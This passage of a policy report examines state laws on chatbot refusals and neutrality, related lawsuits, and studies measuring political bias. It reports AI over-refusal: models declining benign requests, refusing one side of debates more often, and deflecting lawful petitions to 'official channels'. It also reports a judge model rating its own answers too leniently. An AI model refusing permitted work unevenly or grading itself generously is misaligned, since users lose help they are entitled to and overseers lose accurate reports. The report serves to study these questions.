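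On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the ban on hold while xAI appeals, which Frank had refused to do. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes the order as a single sentence without reasons. Judges rarely grant such a request unless they think the challenger has a fair chance of winning, but the order does not decide the First Amendment question. The court does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December.

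### Damages and state lawsuits

A jury verdict can push a company toward refusing as effectively as a statute, but with less warning about what to refuse. The *Garcia* suit over Sewell Setzer's death ended in a settlement. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods.

States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and Texas on October 23. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas's attorney general accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceiving and harming Texans. His office alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and got minors addicted. He wants a court to make OpenAI block minors and get each new model approved by a court-appointed evaluator.

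The request for an evaluator is the part of the suit most open to challenge. If a model's answers are speech, requiring official approval before anyone releases a model resembles a prior restraint, the kind of restriction that courts distrust most. OpenAI might also argue that Paxton singled it out, since he was running for the Senate with Musk's financial support and, as Klibanoff notes, Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's deepfakes. But courts seldom accept selective enforcement as a defense, and Paxton had already sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox.

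These suits give companies more reason to refuse than to answer. A bereaved family may claim millions, while a user who is refused an essay about rifles loses a few minutes and could not recover damages under HB 20. A cautious company will therefore refuse more than any statute requires, including lawful requests that resemble the ones in the lawsuits.

Constitutional limits apply to damages too, because a court that enforces a verdict exercises government power. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), the Fifth Circuit threw out a verdict against the magazine over the death of a 14-year-old who had apparently imitated a practice it described, because the article did not amount to incitement. Ten years later, in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, another appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended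 to help murderers. OpenAI would argue that it is much more like the magazine. The plaintiffs would answer that a magazine does not converse with an individual reader or respond to signs that he is becoming desperate.

### Colorado's discrimination law and *xAI v. Weiser*

Colorado's SB 24-205 prompted the most direct claim so far that a state was dictating a model's opinions, though the law did not mention refusals. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while voicing reservations. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care.

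The act required the developer of such a system to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavor a group. Developers also had to disclose the risks to their customers, the public and the attorney general. Businesses using the systems had to assess their effects and tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them. Each violation could cost $20,000. The act exempted efforts to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". After criticism from several directions, legislators postponed the law to June 30, 2026.

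xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the company filed on April 9, argues that Grok was a high-risk system because employers use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers use it to process documents. On its account, the law would have forced it to alter Grok until the model's answers matched Colorado's views on racial justice, and the diversity exemption proved that the state was choosing between good and bad discrimination. It relied on *303 Creative* and *Hurley*, the cases that stop a state from making people deliver its message. It also called the law vague, said that it regulated business outside Colorado, and claimed that it denied equal protection.

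The compelled-viewpoint claim was not xAI's strongest. The exemption allowed efforts to increase diversity but required nobody to make them. In *FAIR*, the Supreme Court also observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still not be a law about speech. A ranking of job applicants is closer to that sign than to an essay. The claim is more persuasive if a developer can reduce its legal risk only by changing how the model answers everyone, including people who ask about race and hiring for a term paper. A developer could also have responded by making its chatbot refuse to rank applicants, in which case a law about discrimination would have led to refusals.

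xAI has described its products differently in its two lawsuits. In Colorado it called Grok's output its own speech. In Minnesota, according to the state's brief, it described Grok's image generator as a tool and its pictures as ones "that users create". The two descriptions concern different products, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a judge in either case may ask about the other.

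The Justice Department moved to join the Colorado suit on April 24. It relied on the Equal Protection Clause, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). It argued that liability for uneven effects would push companies to discriminate to even them out, and that the exemption openly allowed discrimination. The FTC later argued that federal consumer-protection rules override the same law.

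Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who had called the law "really problematic", joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it on April 27. Under the agreement, Rocky Mountain Voice reported, xAI has 28 days to request an injunction once Weiser has finished writing rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the state may not punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also covers any law that replaces SB 24-205.

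The legislature then removed much of the dispute. On May 14, SB 26-189 repealed and replaced the act before it had taken effect, and companies must comply with the new version from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Rocky Mountain Voice had predicted from an early draft that the provisions xAI attacked would disappear.

xAI's suit continued after Colorado replaced the law it challenged. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that the suit was still open, that enforcement remained suspended, and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the new rules on October 26. No court appears to have ruled on any of xAI's claims. If the company does not amend its complaint to challenge SB 26-189, a judge may dismiss the claims about the old act as moot, leaving another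 case to decide whether a state may shape a model's answers in the name of fairness.

### Which conflicts are real

Two laws conflict only if a company cannot obey both. The table applies the hypothetical neutrality statute from the earlier constitutional analysis to each sample request. That statute forbids refusals based on the political viewpoint a user asks the chatbot to express, but it does not protect requests for unlawful material. The last row adds a request that mixes politics with self-harm.

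| Request | What pushes the company to refuse | Does the neutrality statute forbid refusing? | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on one side of the rifle debate | No law | Yes, if the chatbot writes the other side | None; the company can write both |
| News article presenting a false fraud claim as true | Defamation law, if the story accuses a real person or company | Only if the refusal depends on which party the story helps | Apparent; the exception covers the defamatory version |
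| Passage degrading a religious group | The company's own rules | Yes, if the passage counts as political | Real, but between the statute and company policy |
| Instructions for a politically motivated attack | Criminal law, if the company knows the purpose; damages suits | No, because the cause makes no difference | Apparent |
| Essay praising suicide as political protest, for a user who has spoken of wanting to die | California's SB 243; damages suits | Possibly | Real, though narrow |

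The attack instructions are among the easiest cases, because the company refuses to give them whatever the requester's cause. It therefore doesn't need the exception for unlawful material, which would not cover every such refusal. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb while knowing that the person plans a violent federal crime, but a chatbot company seldom knows that, and general information about explosives is often lawful. The poem praising an attacker is a harder case. No statute requires a company to refuse it, but after a shooting the company's lawyers may want it to. If they single out the movement behind the latest shooting, the neutrality statute applies, and it has no exception for fear of a lawsuit.

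Some laws target false election material, but they have little bearing on a written article. A Minnesota statute makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without consent within 90 days of an election, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or sway the result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the statute in February 2026. The statute covers fake recordings and images and punishes the people who spread them. A company could decline to fake a candidate's voice for either party and obey both this statute and a neutrality law.

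No American law requires a general-purpose chatbot to refuse to degrade a religion, and under *R.A.V.* a state law that did so would very likely be unconstitutional. An employer might still want the chatbot to refuse, because insults that circulate at work can support a harassment claim. Since most such insults are lawful, the neutrality statute would override the developer's own judgment rather than conflict with a legal duty to refuse.

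The duties to refuse and to stay neutral can conflict over self-harm. For example, a user might ask for an essay supporting a bill to legalize assisted dying. California's phrase "suicide content" is unlikely to cover that essay, even though it might if read literally, because the state has allowed assisted dying since 2016. The company can let its chatbot write essays for and against the bill, and add a crisis line if the user seems to be in danger.

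The protest essay is different because California's law favors one message. The chatbot may urge the user to live but may not encourage the user to die. A neutrality statute that exempts only unlawful speech does not clearly allow that preference. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting one. A person can therefore lawfully write some things that California requires a chatbot to withhold.

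The developer's best defense is to show that the chatbot refuses the same request whatever the cause. If it declines to praise a protest suicide against a war and also declines to praise one in support of the war, the user's politics made no difference. The state could reply that "suicide is a legitimate form of protest" is itself a political opinion. A court would probably side with the developer (perhaps an 80% chance), but a careful drafter would remove the doubt by adding a sentence that exempts refusals required by another law. HB 20 has no such exemption, and its nearest exception covers only expression that federal law specifically authorizes a platform to censor.

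When the conflicting laws come from different states, a company can vary its product by location. xAI told the Minnesota court that it would suspend features for users in the state, according to MPR News (2026). Varying a product by state is fairly easy with a filter, but harder with a refusal trained into a model that serves every state.

### Why a duty to refuse meets the same objection

A developer could use many of the same precedents against a law that requires refusals as against one that forbids them. Requiring refusals compels silence and forbidding them compels speech, but in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court said this difference is "without constitutional significance" for protected speech. A rule against "hateful" or "extremist" answers would also distinguish between viewpoints, just as a neutrality law aimed at helping one side does.

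Legislators have more freedom within the long-established categories of unprotected speech, such as obscenity, true threats and sexual images of real children. Incitement is also unprotected, but only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A law that requires chatbots to refuse material in these categories is fairly safe, provided it doesn't favor one side within them. Minnesota's brief uses an example from *R.A.V.*: a government may punish threats against the president, but it may not punish only those that mention a particular policy.

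States cannot simply add to the list of unprotected kinds of speech. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court rejected the idea that legislators may remove protection from a kind of speech because its harms outweigh its benefits. Encouraging suicide fits the existing categories poorly, partly because suicide is not a crime and so is hard to describe as "lawless action". Fake nude images fit only in part. Those made from photographs of real children are the easiest to ban, while a realistic picture of an adult may be neither obscene nor defamatory.

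A state can also restrict speech outside the unprotected categories if it can justify the law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court upheld a ban on spreading real private sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny, because the harm was severe and the legislature had defined the offense tightly. Laws that protect minors may face a lower standard. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. California's rule on explicit images for minors is therefore likely to survive. Its suicide rule is less certain, with perhaps a 60 percent chance of surviving, because the state's interest is so strong and companies can direct their protocols at users in danger.

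The exceptions in HB 20 and the first version of HB 149 largely follow the same categories, so a refusal law that stays within those categories rarely conflicts with a neutrality law. The two kinds of law conflict over lawful speech, where either may fail in court.

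## How safety training produces uneven refusals, and what has been measured

Most chatbot refusals result from the developer's own rules and the training that turns those rules into behavior, not from a statute. That training can leave a model readier to argue one side of a question than the other, even when no rule mentions politics. Companies and outside researchers measured this several times in 2025 and 2026. Most models refused few political requests, but the refusals often fell mainly on one side.

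### From a written rule to a refusal

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and at that stage it refuses almost nothing. The developer adds refusals afterwards, using a written policy, example conversations, graders that score the model's answers, and filters that run outside the model. Any of these can lead a chatbot to refuse requests expressing some viewpoints more often than others, even when the rule being applied names no viewpoint.

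A written policy can be a long rulebook like OpenAI's or a set of short statements of character. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several statements that the company has used in training since early 2024. One commits Claude to avoiding "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views, sow division" or serve as propaganda. It names no party, but it doesn't specify which rhetoric alters views unduly or sows division. Pamphlets for mass deportation and for abolishing the immigration police both divide people, but a reader who sympathizes with one may notice only the other's divisiveness.

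The same document says that Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. This is in tension with the statement about rhetoric when a user requests a persuasive essay on rifles. Training has to balance the two, and the balance may differ between guns and abortion without anyone at the company having chosen that.

Next, the developer collects example conversations in which the assistant answers or declines as the policy requires, and trains the model to imitate them. The model learns whichever features of a request tend to go with a refusal, and some of those features have nothing to do with harm. Suppose the people writing examples for a rule against hateful content make 80 of their 100 refused requests insults to immigrants, because they have seen those insults most often. The model may learn to associate harsh words about immigration with refusal, and then decline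 a calm essay in favor of lower immigration but not one in favor of open borders, which would contain few of those words.

Uneven refusal of harmless requests is a form of over-refusal, which Anthropic defines as refusing to respond to benign prompts. Developers can reduce it by training on harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with full answers. If they add more of these examples for one side's topics than for the other's, refusals remain uneven.

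Third, the model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In practice, the model learns a rule as the grader applies it. The grader may be a person, a "reward model" trained to predict people's ratings, or another language model following written instructions. Anthropic uses this method to reward answers that come closer to its character statements.

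When people judged whether pairs of political answers were even-handed in one of Anthropic's evaluations, they agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. Pairs of AI graders agreed 92 to 94 percent of the time, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate, since two models can make the same mistakes. The raters' own politics may matter too. Many chatbots answer political questionnaires from the libertarian left, and Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, describe the dominant explanation as the Western liberal values of the people who rated the training answers.

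Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) acknowledges that the company chose a wide safety margin for its cybersecurity filters and that they will keep blocking some benign uses. Those filters don't target political subjects, but a filter against extremist recruiting would face the same trade-off. Its false alarms would mostly affect lawful movements whose everyday vocabulary resembles that of violent groups.

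A company can also change a model's behavior without any training by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic found that its system prompt can substantially affect political answers. Its September card reports that safety instructions in the prompt also improved the handling of harmful requests. Business customers who build on Claude do not have to use those instructions, so a test of Anthropic's own app may be a poor guide to how a customer's product behaves.

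### Partial answers

Developers have been moving away from flat refusals. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a training method it calls "safe completions". Earlier models had learned to either answer or refuse each request, largely by guessing what the user intended. The newer method grades the model's answer instead, penalizing unsafe content and otherwise rewarding helpfulness. A model can then explain in general terms how a class of explosive works but leave out the recipe.

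According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic puts filters in front of Claude Fable 5 that flag requests about a few subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology. The system can then refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model, in which case it tells the user.

Partial answers serve most users better than refusals do, but they make unevenness harder to detect. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, treat a reply like "I do not endorse this, but you could do the following" as a partial refusal. The user can at least see the reservation in that reply, whereas a model can weaken an essay without telling the user.

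Yadav and colleagues also propose a way to separate safety refusals from political ones. They assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, based partly on tweets that governments or the platform had removed. For each prompt they extracted the topics and asked the model a bland question instead: can it answer questions about those topics? If the model refuses even that, they count the refusal as censorship, because nothing harmful remains in the request. They then calculate

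S = 1 − (R_c / R_r)

where R_r is the refusal rate on the original prompts and R_c is the rate on the bland versions. A model that refused 20 percent of the originals and 5 percent of the bland questions would have S = 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of its refusals disappeared with the sensitive wording. They conclude that most of the seven models they tested perform some censorship. The method detects an aversion to a subject, though, and a model can avoid a subject without favoring either side of it.

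### The paired-prompt test and its limits

A paired-prompt test checks directly for viewpoint bias by comparing a model's answers to matching requests from opposing sides. Anthropic's version, which it released publicly in November 2025, contains 1,350 pairs of requests, from persuasive essays to jokes, on 150 topics. An AI grader scores each pair on whether the two answers are equally deep and helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused.

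Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent on even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. Llama 4 refused 9 percent of requests, Opus 4.1 5 percent, Sonnet 4.5 3 percent and Grok 4 almost none. These models are now old, and the comparison was not quite equal, because Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the others with one. Anthropic also graded its own products, using one of its own models. When it used GPT-5 as the grader instead, the results were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.86 across models on even-handedness.

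Anthropic published each model's refusals as a single total, which does not show how many fell on each side. Even a model that declines only one request in a hundred could be declining the same side every time.

Refusal counts also miss bad answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's and GPT-5's grades on 250 prompts and finds that they disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree, without writing what the user had asked for. Claude graded those pairs as failures. Under GPT-5's reading, a model could avoid one side's requests this way and still score well.

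Testers also have to decide which prompts count as a pair. Essays for and against a rifle ban are closely matched, but articles accusing each party of stealing the same election are not if one accusation has better evidence. As with the proposed federal audits, treating those articles as a pair can make accuracy look like bias, but a tester who drops them will miss a model that more readily writes one party's falsehoods.

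A single pair proves little because small changes in wording change the results so much. Most tests also send one short request with no history, while many chatbots remember their users. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit designed to address this problem. Just before the November midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer for partisan slant. A company that tests its model only through fresh accounts would miss any slant that depends on what the chatbot has learned about the user.

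### Refusals to argue against a position

The largest count of one-sided refusals comes from *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026). They asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For every combination they requested ten passages in favor of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, for a total of 73,914 passages. They searched the answers for refusal phrases in each language and checked every hit by hand.

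The researchers confirmed 790 refusals, about 1 percent of the answers. Of these, 554 were refusals to argue against the position, 194 were refusals to argue for it, and 42 were refusals of neutral requests. The ratio of "con" to "pro" refusals was 2.86 to 1. The models refused about 2.2 percent of "con" requests and 0.8 percent of "pro" requests.

The table gives each model's refusals, along with the share of its answer pairs that an AI judge found even-handed.

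| Model | Refusals (of 6,720 requests) | Pro side | Con side | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 366 | 107 | 256 | 83.7% |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 199 | 61 | 107 | 79.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 100 | 7 | 90 | 78.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 12 | 27 | 81.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 35 | 1 | 33 | 84.8% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 33 | 3 | 29 | 69.2% |
| Command A | 15 | 2 | 11 | 78.0% |
| Mistral Small | 2 | 0 | 1 | 97.1% |
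| Grok 4 Fast | 1 | 1 | 0 | 89.9% |
| Mistral Large | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.6% |

Three models account for 84 percent of the refusals, so the overall ratio mostly reflects their behavior. The other eight also declined the "con" side more often, by 101 to 19, a steeper ratio on a much smaller count. Every model with more than one refusal showed the same pattern.

The "pro" requests supported things like environmental policies, security measures, national identity and religious practice. These do not all belong to one party, so "pro" and "con" do not correspond to left and right. Some pairs were also not true opposites. For example, a rule against demeaning women might block a request for a report "opposing gender equality" but would not block its counterpart. The templates also produce requests for a report "opposing climate change", which counts as "con" although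 most people would read it as support for environmental policy. The ratio is good evidence that these models refuse some arguments more often than their opposites, but weak evidence about which party this disadvantages.

Refusals were the smaller part of the imbalance. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found 14.5 percent of the pairs uneven, and in those pairs the "pro" side got the better help 11.5 times as often as the "con" side. The imbalance was greatest on gender, immigration and climate change. The "con" essays also contained more hedging, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The four models that almost never refused also did worse on those three topics. Aya Expanse refused only 33 requests but had the lowest even-handedness score.

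Those percentages depend on which model judges the answers. On the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini rated 85.9 percent even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2 percent, though the least even-handed topics and the favored side were the same. The researchers rejected a third candidate, Cohere's Command A. It rated its own answers even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did, and it apparently applied the refusal scale backwards. A developer that used such a grader in training would train its model to repeat the grader's errors.

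The study, which focused mainly on language, estimated where each model's "neutral" passages fell between that model's own arguments for and against. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. However, 88 percent of the total variation came from differences in wording between prompts given to the same model in the same language on the same topic. An American regulator who tested only in English would therefore learn little about the responses Spanish-speaking users receive. One who relied on a handful of screenshots would mostly be measuring the effect of phrasing.

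### Changing only the place

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models: four American, four Chinese and two smaller open-weight ones. They wrote 72 political requests about lawful, nonviolent activity, such as writing a statement or organizing a petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, for a total of 216 prompts. They solved the mirror-image problem by changing only the city names and the word for the government between versions.

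| Refusal rate, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined when the cities were Chinese, directing the user to official channels instead.

The Chinese models refused requests critical of the government 15 points more often than matched requests supporting it. They refused requests that involved organizing other people 27 points more often than those that didn't, even when the rally was pro-government. A rule against all organizing would be viewpoint-neutral, so only part of the pattern is a restriction on viewpoint.

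The American models treated mild criticism and mild praise alike. But when a request involved mobilizing people, their refusal rate was about 14 percentage points higher for the anti-government version than for the pro-government one. Nearly all of their refusals concerned China, and no American law requires such refusals. A plausible explanation is that the models had learned to associate organizing against the Chinese government with danger, perhaps to the organizers, but the study cannot confirm this.

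The form of refusal also varied by language. The Chinese models deflected in 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese, for instance by recommending official channels without helping, and in 2 percent of those in English. Counting only explicit refusals would have overstated how often the models helped in Chinese.

Comparing companies was much less informative than comparing requests. Chinese models appeared 18.4 points more reluctant about politics than the other models, beyond any difference in general caution. But a gap at least that large appeared in 24 percent of the possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four, and the gap vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Claims that one country's or company's models are "more censored" need this kind of check.

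Research in July 2026 suggested a similar unevenness in how chatbots treat foreign leaders. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported that major models are likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders, and Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) described the same gap as a greater readiness to criticize Western leaders. This gap could arise without any political motive if a developer trained its models to be careful about the speech laws of the countries where they operate.

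### What the companies report about their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing political questions.

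Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias. Refusals were among the rarest problems. The models stayed close to neutral on calm questions but became less neutral on angry ones, and strongly worded liberal questions had a larger effect than strongly worded conservative ones.

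OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. The estimate covers all answers, including those about recipes and spreadsheet formulas, so it mainly reflects how seldom people discuss politics with ChatGPT. At a billion answers a day, up to 100,000 could still be biased.

The definition of a political refusal matters more for neutrality laws. OpenAI counts a refusal as bias only if the model had no "valid justification" under its own rulebook. Refusals that the rulebook requires therefore count as unbiased, even if they all fall on one political side. This is a sensible way to find training errors, but it assumes that the rules are neutral, which a critic would dispute. The liberal and conservative questions also aren't exact counterparts. One asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", and another asks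 why it doesn't use the military against an invasion.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model, report on both over-refusal and political balance. In June, Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It ranked Claude Opus 5, released in July, among its best recent models on that measure, and in September it reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. Mythos 5.1 also gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, which illustrates a tradeoff in training, since making a model less likely to refuse harmless requests can also make it less likely to refuse harmful ones.

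Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.8's refusals tended to be over-elaborate, and that the model was substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions. Acknowledging opposing views more often is an improvement only if the model does so for both sides. A model that started adding objections to every essay against immigration, but to none in favor of it, would score higher on that measure while becoming less neutral.

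### Unequal effect and intent

All of these tests measure effects, but most of the state texts on refusals require intent. American discrimination law already distinguishes between the two. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that federal employment law can forbid a hiring test that excludes far more Black applicants than white ones and has no connection to the job, whatever the employer's motive. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a Massachusetts rule that overwhelmingly favored men by giving veterans priority for state jobs. It held that a discriminatory purpose under the Constitution means choosing a policy "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

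GPT-5.4-mini's 256 refusals against 107 would be a serious problem under a standard like the one in *Griggs*, assuming the pairs were fair. They would prove little under the *Feeney* standard, because the numbers would look the same whether OpenAI wrote a one-sided rule, graded carelessly, or failed to notice a pattern in its examples.

Liu and colleagues went further than most in trying to narrow the possible causes. The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. When the researchers asked the models to classify the same requests, the three that cooperated fully identified the harmless criticism correctly 95 percent of the time, which rules out an inability to tell criticism from organizing. Outside testing still left at least three possible explanations: developers who play it safe because vague rules carry heavy penalties, safety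 training that has spread from neighboring subjects, and slanted training documents. Only the first involves a decision about politics, and even that may be a decision to avoid fines.

The company holds the evidence that could show whether uneven refusals were deliberate, including the written criteria, the example conversations, the graders' instructions, and any test results that staff saw before release. A rule telling graders to mark down one party's arguments would prove intent. An instruction like Anthropic's, which rewards answers that don't reveal whether Claude is conservative or liberal, is good evidence against intent. It isn't conclusive, because a company can write a neutral instruction and ignore the results. An outside test alone would probably persuade a court of intent less than one time in ten. But a large, repeated gap in refusals between fairly matched prompts would give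 an attorney general a reasonable basis for demanding the records.

### Can a chatbot be neutral at all?

Many people who study political bias doubt that anyone can build a neutral chatbot, and Anthropic and OpenAI partly agree. Anthropic writes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". OpenAI's staff wrote example answers to show what objectivity looks like, and even those did not score zero for bias on the company's own test.

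Debevc and colleagues studied the Political Compass, a 2001 questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. Its center is hard to treat as neutral because it does not match the average opinion of any public, since a moderate position in one country may be radical in another. A model can also land in the center by answering at random. Across 300 variations in wording, language and format, the same models' scores varied considerably, so a single score reflects the test as much as the model.

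Adding more criteria does not help, because someone must still choose where to stop. Anthropic points out that almost no model would pass if graders required words like "although" to appear in the same place in both essays, and that graders who checked only length would miss loaded language. Someone must also decide which questions deserve balance. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but on some questions, such as medical treatment for transgender teenagers, whether a consensus exists is part of the political dispute.

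These are good reasons to distrust a law that demands a neutral chatbot without defining the term, but much weaker reasons not to measure neutrality. Models given identical prompts scored from 66 to 97 percent on Anthropic's test and from 69 to almost 100 percent in the multilingual study, which would be surprising if neutrality were meaningless. Graders from rival companies gave different scores but mostly ranked the same models lower.

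Refusals are also easier to judge than slant, because noticing that a model helped with a petition in one city and declined the same petition in another doesn't require defining a political center. On close mirror pairs, a developer can probably bring the gap in refusals near zero. In the multilingual study, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large declined none of their 6,720 requests, but those were requests for ordinary advocacy. A developer that also wants its model to refuse a degrading passage about a religious group, or a poem praising an attacker, cannot close the gap by answering everything. It has to decide which requests are truly opposites before it can tell whether its refusals are even.

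## Writing and testing refusal criteria that are neutral between viewpoints

A developer cannot show that its refusals are neutral between viewpoints until it has written down what its model should refuse and why. The main chatbot companies already publish part of this. A grader could apply some of their rules without taking a political side, but others depend on words such as "extremist" that two honest graders could interpret differently.

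### What developers publish now

OpenAI's ban on targeted political persuasion is probably the most neutral political rule that any large developer has published. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model may write a speech urging the public to vote for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The rule applies "regardless of the political topic", and its sample requests would help several causes, including a ban on abortion and a campaign against the Indian government. A grader only has to check whom the message targets. The model should also offer a version for a broad audience, so the user still gets an argument for the chosen side.

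The company's rule on hateful content combines a neutral test with judgment. It bars text that demeans people for their race, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits, and its examples protect several groups. The model should decline to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, to write "no white people" in an advertisement for a roommate, and to supply taunts for a gay schoolmate. It should agree to write that "conversion therapy" is harmful, because that criticizes a practice, not a group. But graders still have to decide what "demeans" someone and, because the list of protected groups ends with "etc.," which other groups it covers.

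The rule on extremism leaves the most to judgment. It forbids content that praises or aids "extremist agendas that promote violence", but does not define "extremist", and its examples concern only ISIS and an old antisemitic leaflet. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI tells models to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, under a heading that calls him a violent extremist. If a model refused to write a poem about an attacker, the user could fairly ask why it would write an argument for Stalin. OpenAI might answer that an essay about Soviet industry does not promote violence today, but the rule does not include that distinction.

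In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith explain that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, and reserves absolute rules for a few extreme cases, such as help with a bioweapons attack. They concede that clear rules are more transparent and make violations easier to identify. They want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and they want it to give the best case for "most viewpoints" on request, but they do not list the exceptions. This approach may handle satire and history better than a rigid rule would, but it gives an auditor much less to check a refusal against.

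Both companies also have usage policies, which govern what customers may do with a model and do not always match the rules for the model itself. OpenAI's Model Spec notes that its usage policies prohibit political campaigning, although the model will write a speech for a candidate. Anthropic once prohibited all campaign and lobbying material. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters, which brought the policy closer to OpenAI's rule on persuasion.

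Other developers publish less detail. Google asks Gemini to present several perspectives on political topics unless the user wants a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that the model refused less than 2 percent of requests on debated political and social topics and rarely refused one side alone. Anthropic's test that November found that Llama 4 refused 9 percent of a different set of prompts, so a refusal rate means little unless the company also publishes its prompts. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorized change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publishing a system prompt discloses the model's standing instructions but not the example conversations used to train it.

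None of these rules binds every product built on the models. OpenAI, for example, lets a business customer instruct a chatbot to oppose affirmative action. A developer's evidence of neutrality therefore covers little beyond its own app unless it also tests its customers' products.

### A record for each refusal rule

A developer could keep a short record for each category of refusal. The table shows a sample record for the degrading passage and another for the attack instructions. The company, its staff and the dates are invented.

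| Field | Degrading a religious group | Instructions for a political attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Harassment and intimidation of people because of their faith | Death and injury |
| Test | Does the text call people inferior, disgusting or less than human because of their religion or lack of one? | Would the answer make it materially easier to injure people, whatever the reason for doing so? |
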